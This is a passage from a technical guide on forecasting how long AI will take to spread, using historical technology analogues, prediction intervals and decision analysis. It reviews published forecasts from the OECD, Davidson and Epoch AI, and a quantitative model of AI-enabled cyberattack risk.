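|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 to 61 years | 49% |
| 4 years | 2.4 to 70 years | 37% |
| 7 years | 1.2 to 105 years | 45% |
| 9 years | 1.0 to 107 years | 48% |
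| 15 years | 1.0 to 87 years | 53% |
| 30 years | 1.8 to 33 years | 64% |

The middle cases affect the range, as does the 30-year one. Removing the 9-year lag raises the upper end to 107 years, because the remaining four lags are more spread out and the multiplier for four cases is larger. The chance of a lag of ten years or less is more stable than either end of the range, so a forecast that depends on it is less fragile than one that depends on the slowest 5% of outcomes.

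The forecaster can use the same exercise to test the method by checking whether the range from four lags contains the fifth. The t interval contains the omitted lag all five times. The plug-in method, which treats the estimated spread as the true one, misses the 4-year and 30-year lags. The min–max range always misses the smallest and largest lags, so it succeeds in (n − 2)/n of the checks. For five analogues that is 60%, the same coverage the ordering argument gives for a min–max range from four.

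However, passing five checks is weak evidence for a method. Even if the checks were independent, a method with only 70% coverage would pass all five about 17% of the time, and they aren't fully independent because the samples overlap.

### Whether the uncertainty changes the decision

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government could fund a retraining program for $40 million. The program saves $100 million if AI reaches wide use within ten years of gaining a capability, and $20 million if it takes longer. The forecaster first runs the model at both ends of the 90% range for this lag. The program gains $60 million after costs if the lag is 1.7 years and loses $20 million if it is 61 years, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to fund it.

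The next step is to find the probability at which the program breaks even. If p is the chance of wide use within ten years, the program breaks even when

100p + 20(1 − p) = 40

which gives p = 25%. The five lags put the chance at 49%, and it stays at 37% or more whichever one the forecaster leaves out. AI would have to spread about 1.8 times more slowly than its analogues suggest before the chance fell to 25%. Five analogues are therefore enough for a government that wants the best average result, even though the longest lag in the range is about 36 times the shortest.

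If the program cost $15 million, it would be worth funding at both ends of the range, and the government wouldn't need a forecast of the lag. At $65 million, the break-even chance would be 56%, and the program would look worthwhile only if the 30-year technology were left off the list. The forecaster should then tell the government that the answer depends on that one technology.

Decision analysts judge whether further research is worthwhile by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before deciding. If the program costs $40 million, the government would start it on current evidence. If it could learn AI's exact lag first, it would cancel the program whenever the lag was over ten years. There is a 51% chance of that, and cancelling would avoid a $20 million loss. Knowing the exact lag is therefore worth about $10 million, and no research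 on the lag could be worth more for this program. The figure is about $17 million for the $65 million program and zero for the $15 million one.

One more analogue provides much less than perfect information. A sixth technology with a lag of 60 years would lower the chance of wide use within ten years from 49% to 39%. No single new lag, however long, would lower it below about 36%, because an extreme lag also widens the distribution. Finding a sixth analogue therefore has no value for the $40 million decision unless it changes the forecaster's view of which technologies resemble AI.

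### How forecasts from analogues have performed

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested whether analogies help experts predict decisions in conflicts. It used eight real cases, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and artists occupying a gallery. For each case, experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

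Green and Armstrong (2004), a working version of the paper, describes the procedure. Each expert listed similar conflicts, rated their similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one on a list of possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, with a rule for breaking ties. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. The researchers compared 97 forecasts from analogies with 106 unaided ones, and analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts.

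The rule was also more accurate than the experts' final predictions, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule. This is some support for fixing the calculation in advance and following it.

Some sources cite a much higher figure, 60%, but it applies only to experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. That group produced 23 forecasts. If those forecasts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 80%. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy* compares the 60% with the 32% for unaided experts without mentioning that the 60% applies only to this group.

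Experts who recalled two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, against 38% for those who recalled one. People who can recall several may simply know more about the subject, so this doesn't prove that a second analogy improves a forecast. For this kind of question, the most similar analogy was a better guide than all of them combined. The researchers tried four ways of combining them, and each was right only 39% or 40% of the time.

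Numerical forecasts have given a different result. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting*, predicted annual US sales of 21 consumer electronics products launched after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones. Their 23 analogues were older products, such as fax machines and camcorders, and they used only data up to 1995 for these. They borrowed two parameters of the Bass model, a standard description of how products spread:

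new buyers in a year = p × (m − Y) + q × (Y/m) × (m − Y)

Here m is the eventual number of buyers and Y is the number who have already bought. The parameter p measures how readily people buy on their own, and q measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest.

Goodwin and colleagues tested several ways of choosing p and q on 210 yearly sales figures. They expressed each product's average error as a percentage of its average annual sales:

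| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, known afterward | 14% |
| The best single analogue, known afterward | 30% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53% |
| Average of the 5 most similar | 53% |
| Weighted average of the 3 most similar | 59% |
| The most similar analogue | 65% |
| One analogue chosen at random | 69% |
| Averages from two published studies | 69% and 103% |

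Averaging several analogues clearly helped, but using more than five or six added little. This is roughly what the prediction interval formula suggests. With the spread fixed, the term √(1 + 1/n) falls by 28% as the number of analogues, n, rises from 1 to 23, while the actual error fell by 23%. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the Bass model isn't a simple average.

The researchers scored products' similarity on 13 features, including price, portability and launch date, but the most similar product was, surprisingly, not a significantly better analogue than a random one. Some of the features may have been irrelevant and obscured the useful ones. This result is another reason to avoid extreme similarity weights when forecasting AI's lag.

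Averaging the 23 analogues also couldn't remove a bias they all shared. Newer products tended to have higher values of q, so even a regression that adjusted for product features underestimated q by 0.26 on average. Nobody could have measured this change in 1995. Forecasts for AI could be biased in the same way if something has changed since the analogues spread.

An average error of about 50% may also be optimistic for a real forecast, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated m from the target products' own later sales, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The error also varied widely between products. With all 23 analogues, it was 12% for cable receivers and 116% for personal video recorders.

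Neither study tested adoption lags or the coverage of 90% ranges. The 120-technology backtests come closer to doing so, and they showed that the original forecast ranges were much too narrow. Together, the studies support using several analogues instead of one or none, but they don't justify narrowing the t interval.

### Why a few remembered cases inspire too much confidence

People who state a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, explain this with a naive sampling model, in which people accurately describe the few similar cases they remember but assume the whole population has the same properties as that small sample. Under this model, people can be overconfident even when they aren't biased toward a favored answer.

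The same researchers, Hansson, Juslin and Winman, give the steps in an earlier paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003). Someone asked for the population of Burma might recall four other Asian countries and use the middle half of their populations as a 50% range. If populations followed a normal distribution, that range would contain only 39% of countries even if it were centered correctly, because a small sample understates the spread. Allowing for error in the center reduces the figure to 34%. The plug-in method also understates the spread and ignores error in the center.

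Hansson and colleagues also simulated people who recall three countries and report the smallest and largest populations as a "100%" range. About half of these ranges contained the right answer, as expected from the ordering argument for min–max ranges.

They then ran an experiment with 40 students. Half produced ranges for the populations of countries, and the other half judged the probability that those ranges were right. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the students who had produced the ranges. When the judges later produced their own ranges, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

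A forecaster can use this result by giving a colleague a range, such as 4 to 30 years, and asking how likely AI's lag is to fall inside it. The colleague should think of analogues before seeing the forecaster's list, because in the model the advantage of judging a range disappears if both people recall the same cases.

The evidence for the model isn't conclusive. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) report four experiments that support it, in which people sometimes guessed values they demonstrably knew to be the least probable. But *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* cautions that the success of sampling models generally depends on the sample size they assume. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* adds that most studies of such ranges give people no incentive to state them honestly. Even if people's memories work differently,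 the arithmetic of small samples is reason enough for an AI forecaster to be cautious.

A group can be accurate even when each member remembers very little. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) reexamined a 2006 experiment by Griffiths and Tenenbaum. Participants estimated, for example, how long an 18-year-old man would live, or the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. Their median answers closely matched predictions calculated from the real distributions, which suggested that people know those distributions in detail.

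Mozer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Each simulated person recalls two cases, discards any that are too short to be possible, and answers with the smaller of those that remain. If neither remains, the person adds 30% to the time already passed. With at least 126 simulated people per subject, the median answers fitted the original data better than the more elaborate theory did in six of eight subjects. Two cases per person are therefore enough to explain the results, although people may remember more.

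A panel of AI forecasters would benefit in this way only if its members drew on different cases. If all of them think of electricity, the personal computer and the internet, averaging their answers adds little to what one of them knows.

### When to stop relying on analogues

A forecaster should look for other evidence if fewer than three cases remain after merging related technologies, because two cases give a range too wide to use. The same applies if leaving out one case reverses the decision and there are no comparable technologies left to add. Analogues also help little if the forecaster thinks AI will probably spread by a mechanism none of them had, such as AI systems speeding up their own deployment.

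The usual next step is to ask experts, whose ranges are often too narrow as well. Falconer and colleagues recommend using several experts to reduce the effect of any one person's biases. They also warn against suggesting a value first, because experts tend to adjust too little from it. They describe a way to infer an expert's probability from a choice between two bets. The expert wins a prize either if AI reaches wide use within ten years or if a spinning wheel stops on gray. The interviewer changes the size of the gray area until the expert finds the two bets equally attractive. The gray share of the wheel is then the expert's probability.

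Experts' confidence is a poor basis for weighting their answers. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in research on conflicts, 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. Each expert's record on past questions with known answers is a better basis, and an analyst can use it to correct new estimates. Few people will have such a record for adoption lags.

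If the experts can justify their probabilities only with the same few analogues, or if their answers support opposite decisions, the forecaster can publish scenarios without probabilities. These might describe lags of 3, 10 and 40 years, with the consequences of each and the early signs that would distinguish them. Readers don't need probabilities if their plan works in all three scenarios. Otherwise they have to decide how much weight each one deserves, and may treat the middle one as the forecast. The forecaster should therefore state that the scenarios are not ranked by likelihood and avoid words such as "expected" or "worst case."

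### A checklist for reviewers

1. Check that the lag starts and ends at the same events in the analogues as in the forecasting model.
2. Ask for every technology the forecaster considered, including failures, and the rule for choosing among them.
3. Count the cases again after merging closely related technologies.
4. Compare the width of the range with the multiplier table. A 90% range from five cases should extend about 2.3 standard deviations of the log lags to either side of the center.
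5. If the range runs from the fastest to the slowest analogue, replace any "90%" label with (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 67% for five cases.
6. Recalculate the result without each analogue in turn.
7. Find the lag or probability at which the decision changes, and see whether any of those recalculations crosses it.
8. Ask for a separate number and a reason for any adjustment that makes AI faster or slower than its analogues.
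9. Have someone who hasn't seen the list name their own analogues, then judge the probability of the published range.

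## How published AI forecasts have set such ranges

Several published AI forecasts base a parameter on past cases. Economists at the OECD used three or four earlier technologies, the researcher Tom Davidson used four broad reference classes, and the research organization Epoch AI used the length of one kind of document. In each forecast, the width of the range depends at least as much on the forecasters' judgment as on how much the cases vary.

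### Electricity, computers and mobile phones

In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. For this they needed the share of firms that will use AI in ten years. This is the reverse of an adoption lag, which is the time taken to reach a given level of use. Their 2025 slides with the same title show the two adoption scenarios behind the main estimates. One assumes 23% adoption, in line with electricity, and the other 40%, in line with computers and the internet. They measure time from what they call the user-friendly breakthrough, which is the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI.

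Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, added a fast scenario based on mobile phones, which reached 60%. The method multiplies three numbers for each sector:

productivity gain = gain on tasks done with AI × share of tasks exposed to AI × adoption

The gain on each task is 30% in every scenario. In a sector where AI could speed up half the tasks, 40% adoption gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6% over ten years. Electricity's 23% would give about 3.5%, and the mobile phone's 60% would give 9%. Results for the G7 countries were as follows:

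| Scenario | Analogue | Analogue's adoption after ten years | AI capabilities assumed | Added labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% | Language models of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40% | The same models with added software | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% | The same models with added software | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

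The estimates run from 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, and from 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan.

Adoption explains only part of these ranges, because the slow scenario also assumes weaker AI. Projected US adoption in 2034 doubles from about 30% in the slow scenario to 60% in the fast one, while the productivity gain more than triples. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes mostly from the assumption about capabilities, so comparing the two scenarios doesn't show how much the choice of analogue matters.

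*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the OECD and G20 countries and takes the medium path as its central case. The fast path gives gains about 50% larger on average, and the slow path gives gains about 40% smaller. These are nearly the ratios of the adoption figures, since 60 is 50% more than 40 and 23 is 42% less. An error in the adoption range therefore carries over to the productivity range almost unchanged.

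### How many new cases the OECD range would contain

Filippucci and colleagues call these paths scenarios and attach no probability to them. A reader who treats 23% and 60% as the limits of what is likely needs to know how likely such a range is to contain the next technology's value. The ordering argument puts that probability at 50% for three analogues, or 60% for four if computers and the internet count separately.

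A 90% range needs a scale on which adoption can't go below 0% or above 100%. The log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)) for a share a, works in the same way as logarithms do for lags. Applying the t interval to the log-odds and converting back gives these ranges:

| How the analogues are counted | Number of cases | Coverage of the min–max range | 90% range for AI's adoption after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and the internet separately, at 40% each | 4 | 60% | 11% to 79% |
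| Computers and the internet as one | 3 | 50% | 4% to 91% |
| All digital technologies as one, at 50% | 2 | 33% | Under 0.1% to 99.8% |

Three analogues rule out very little. If gains stay proportional to adoption, a country that gains 1 point a year at 40% adoption would gain 0.1 points a year at 4% adoption, the bottom of the range, and 2.3 points at 91%, the top. Counting computers and the internet separately narrows the range considerably, but the two spread through many of the same offices.

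Leaving out one analogue at a time gives a similar result. The range from the other two contains the 40% case but misses both electricity and mobile phones. If the three cases are exchangeable, the third has a two-thirds probability of falling outside the range of the first two. The OECD economists in effect ran part of this check when they added mobile phones, which fell outside their two-scenario range of 23% to 40%. This wasn't a fair test, since they chose mobile phones specifically to represent fast adoption, but the addition raised their top estimate for the United States from 0.9 points to 1.3.

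The mobile phone is also the least comparable of the analogues. *AI Meets Trade* notes that the 60% figure is a share of individuals, because there were no data on firms. Individuals have adopted AI sooner than firms have, and the same may have been true of phones. The fast scenario does have some other support. AI use by firms in the EU and the United States grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025, and Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if adoption continues along an S-curve, it will reach about 60% in ten years. As with any S-curve fitted to early data, though, the level at which adoption will stop rising is very uncertain.

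How adoption is defined also matters. Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI intensively in core business functions, which they put at about 4% on average across OECD countries in 2024. The OECD (2026) uses a broader count, by which 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025. On that count, AI had almost reached electricity's ten-year level about three years after ChatGPT's release, so the slow scenario already looks too slow, though it is still plausible on the strict count. The historical series for electricity, computers and the internet record the share of firms using each technology, so it isn't obvious which count of AI use matches them better.

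For some countries, the starting level of adoption is so uncertain that the choice of analogue doesn't matter much. The model's estimate of intensive AI use in India is 0.04% of firms, but several informal surveys suggest that adoption there is about 50% higher than in the United States, which would make it about 9.3%. Filippucci and colleagues run the model with both figures. The higher figure is more than 200 times the lower, whereas the fast analogue's adoption is only 2.6 times the slow one's.

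The countries' curves also differ only in timing, so late adopters neither catch up nor stall permanently. Projected adoption in Mexico and Colombia in 2034 ranges from 2% to 10%, depending on the scenario. The ratio between the fast and slow results is larger there than in the United States because both countries are still on the early, steep part of the curve.

The published range assumes a 30% gain on each task and leaves out uncertainty about that figure. The experiments behind it found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Using 14% would cut the productivity estimates by about half, and using 56% would nearly double them, which is a wider range than the three adoption paths produce. The spread between experiments overstates the uncertainty about an average over many tasks, but the published range includes none of that uncertainty.

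A forecaster can also compare the final result with the effect of a past technology. According to Filippucci and colleagues, information and communication technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. The fast scenario's 1.3 points is within that range, and the slow scenario's 0.4 is less than half the low end. This is a useful check on the size of the estimates, but it relies on one case, and *AI Meets Trade* reports that the same technologies contributed much less in Europe.

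### Davidson's reference classes for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when AGI would become possible, not how long its adoption would take. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. Instead, he asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

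The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). This implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would accept. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen from reference classes. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing in each of the next m years is then

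(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves

chance of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson counted 64 years of failure up to 2020 and 16 more years to the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule, which sets N = 2, gives 20%.

The table lists the four reference classes. The last column applies the formula to Davidson's figures.

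| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative | Above 0.5%, with estimates of 4.2% and 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative | Below 8.9% or 4.2% |
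| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative | About 6.4% |

The first class contains 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. If Davidson had matched that median, N would have been 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10%. His preferred N of 300 implies a median of 299 years, four times as long. His reasons for caution are that the list contains only successes and that AGI may be unusually ambitious. Both are sensible, but neither determines how large the adjustment should be.

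The second class is a check on the method. Davidson assumed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. A first-trial probability that is too high would predict more arrivals than that. The third class assumes that two transformative developments have occurred, and its upper limit depends on that count. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. Choosing analogues for an adoption lag involves the same trade-off between data quality and similarity.

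The classes constrain different ends of the range. Without the first class, only the mathematical conjectures would keep the first-trial probability from falling close to zero. Without the second and third, nothing would exclude the optimistic estimate of 1/50. Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the classes. He considered all the arguments fairly weak and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of 3 or more in either direction. Varying the first-trial probability by a factor of 3 around 1/300 gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of between 1.6% and 8.9%.

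A second setting, the number of virtual successes (v), controls how strongly the years of failure count. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n/v), so a low v makes failures count for more. Davidson suggests a higher v when AGI clearly belongs to one reference class whose members were about equally difficult, and a lower v when different classes give conflicting estimates. This setting plays much the same role as the spread in a prior for an adoption lag. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, raising v from 0.1 to 10 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2% to 14%. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, a range over which that chance changes by only 2.5 percentage points.

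### From 4% to 8%, and the spread of 1% to 18%

Davidson's headline estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, about twice the estimate from calendar years alone. He also ran the model with trials defined as percentage increases in AI researchers' total work, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so more trials would fit into each future year. His central settings gave 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computing power. For the headline estimate, he initially put 30% weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights according to how well each version predicted the failures so far.

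The low and high estimates, 1% and 18%, change several settings together:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on AI research starting in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0 | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers' work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0 | 30% | 40% |
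| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. The range of 1% to 18% shows how much the estimate changes when a reasonable person chooses other settings. Unlike a prediction interval, it has no coverage probability. Whether or not AGI arrives by 2036, the outcome would not show whether 1%, 8% or 18% was the right probability.

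The model's distribution also has a much heavier tail than the log-t from the five invented lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years. With N = 300 and yearly trials, the chance that AGI takes more than 1,000 years from 1956 is 299/1299, or 23%, while the log-t gives a lag that long a probability of 0.27%. Both distributions have an infinite average waiting time.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson published it 20 months before ChatGPT's release, and he listed the exclusion of evidence about progress toward AGI among the framework's weaknesses. If someone applied the yearly version at the end of 2025 and judged that AGI had not arrived, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 2.9%. That calculation includes five more years without AGI but ignores how much AI improved during them. Updating on elapsed time alone is reasonable when a forecaster has no other evidence,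 but by 2025 a great deal of other evidence was available.

### Epoch AI and the length of a scientific paper

Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, includes a range built around a single object. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI system whose writing a human judge can't distinguish from an expert's. The answer depends on how much text the judge reads, because small flaws accumulate over a long document. Epoch AI gives the required length a lognormal distribution with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

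Epoch AI anchors its range on the length of a scientific paper, because it considers writing convincing scientific work a strong candidate for a task that would transform the economy once AI mastered it. An average paper of 8.4 pages, at 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, is about 5,600 tokens long. The range came from an internal poll. The distribution has a median of about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers, and gives a 24% chance that less than one paper's length would be enough. The 80% range also includes the length of a 100,000-word book, about 133,000 tokens.

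One object can suggest a center but not a spread, so neither a t interval nor a leave-one-out check is possible. The width of the range comes entirely from the poll. The range is wide compared with those people usually give, with an upper end 111 times the lower.

This width greatly affects the result. If the flaws accumulate evenly, doubling the required length of text means the system's predictions must be twice as close to the best possible ones. The model uses a scaling law in which that gap shrinks very slowly as computing power grows. With the law's central values, and with computing power divided optimally between system size and training data, the gap is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.154. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the computing power needed by about 90, and going from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens multiplies it by about 20 trillion. Epoch AI later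 adjusts the distribution of requirements, partly because the method gives something closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, and the adjustments narrow it.

The poll also set a second parameter, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. Its median is 53, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input in the model. Dividing the first parameter by the second gives the length of text an ideal judge would need. If the two parameters are independent, the median length is about 400 tokens, with an 80% range of 17 to 9,300.

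Epoch AI at first relied on a poll for the rate of algorithmic progress too, with an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. In July 2023 it switched to measured progress in computer vision, and after a later revision the range was 0.244 to 0.775. The ratio between the two ends rose from 2.1 to 3.2, so the estimate from one related field was less certain than the poll's. A separate multiplier allows for language models improving faster or slower than vision systems. In the published specification, its median is 0.66 and its 80% range is about 0.36 to 1.2. The multiplier applies the shift-and-widen adjustment to a single analogue, although it also came from a poll.

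With its default inputs, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. A forecaster who borrows that date is relying heavily on a poll about the length of a document. Epoch AI called its values for the text-length parameters illustrative and highly speculative, and said the results were not its overall view of when such AI would arrive.

### Past cyberattacks adjusted by experts

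A forecaster can also use history for the starting value and experts for the change that AI brings. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors to estimate yearly damage:

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

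The baseline values, which describe attacks with little or no AI, come from data on past threats, case studies and expert review. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI systems reached given scores on two tests of hacking skill. They did this in a Delphi study, making estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale, and a human expert checked these for implausible values.

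Multiplying uncertain inputs widens the range quickly. If each of the four inputs is independently uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, total damage is uncertain by a factor of 9 either way. With a factor of 2 for each input, that falls to a factor of 4. Overconfident inputs can therefore make the final range much too narrow. Murray and colleagues found that the language models expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, especially about more capable AI, so replacing the experts with models could have this effect.

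The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues fitted distributions to each expert's answers, simulated damage separately for each expert, and pooled the results. Pooling the results this way preserves the disagreement, as does combining the distributions from two reference classes.

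The ordering argument would give the min–max range of nine technologies 80% coverage, but it doesn't apply to the answers of nine experts, who are all guessing the same number and can all be wrong in the same direction. Repeating the simulation without each expert in turn would show how much one person influences the result, but not whether the group is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see which factor they disagree about.
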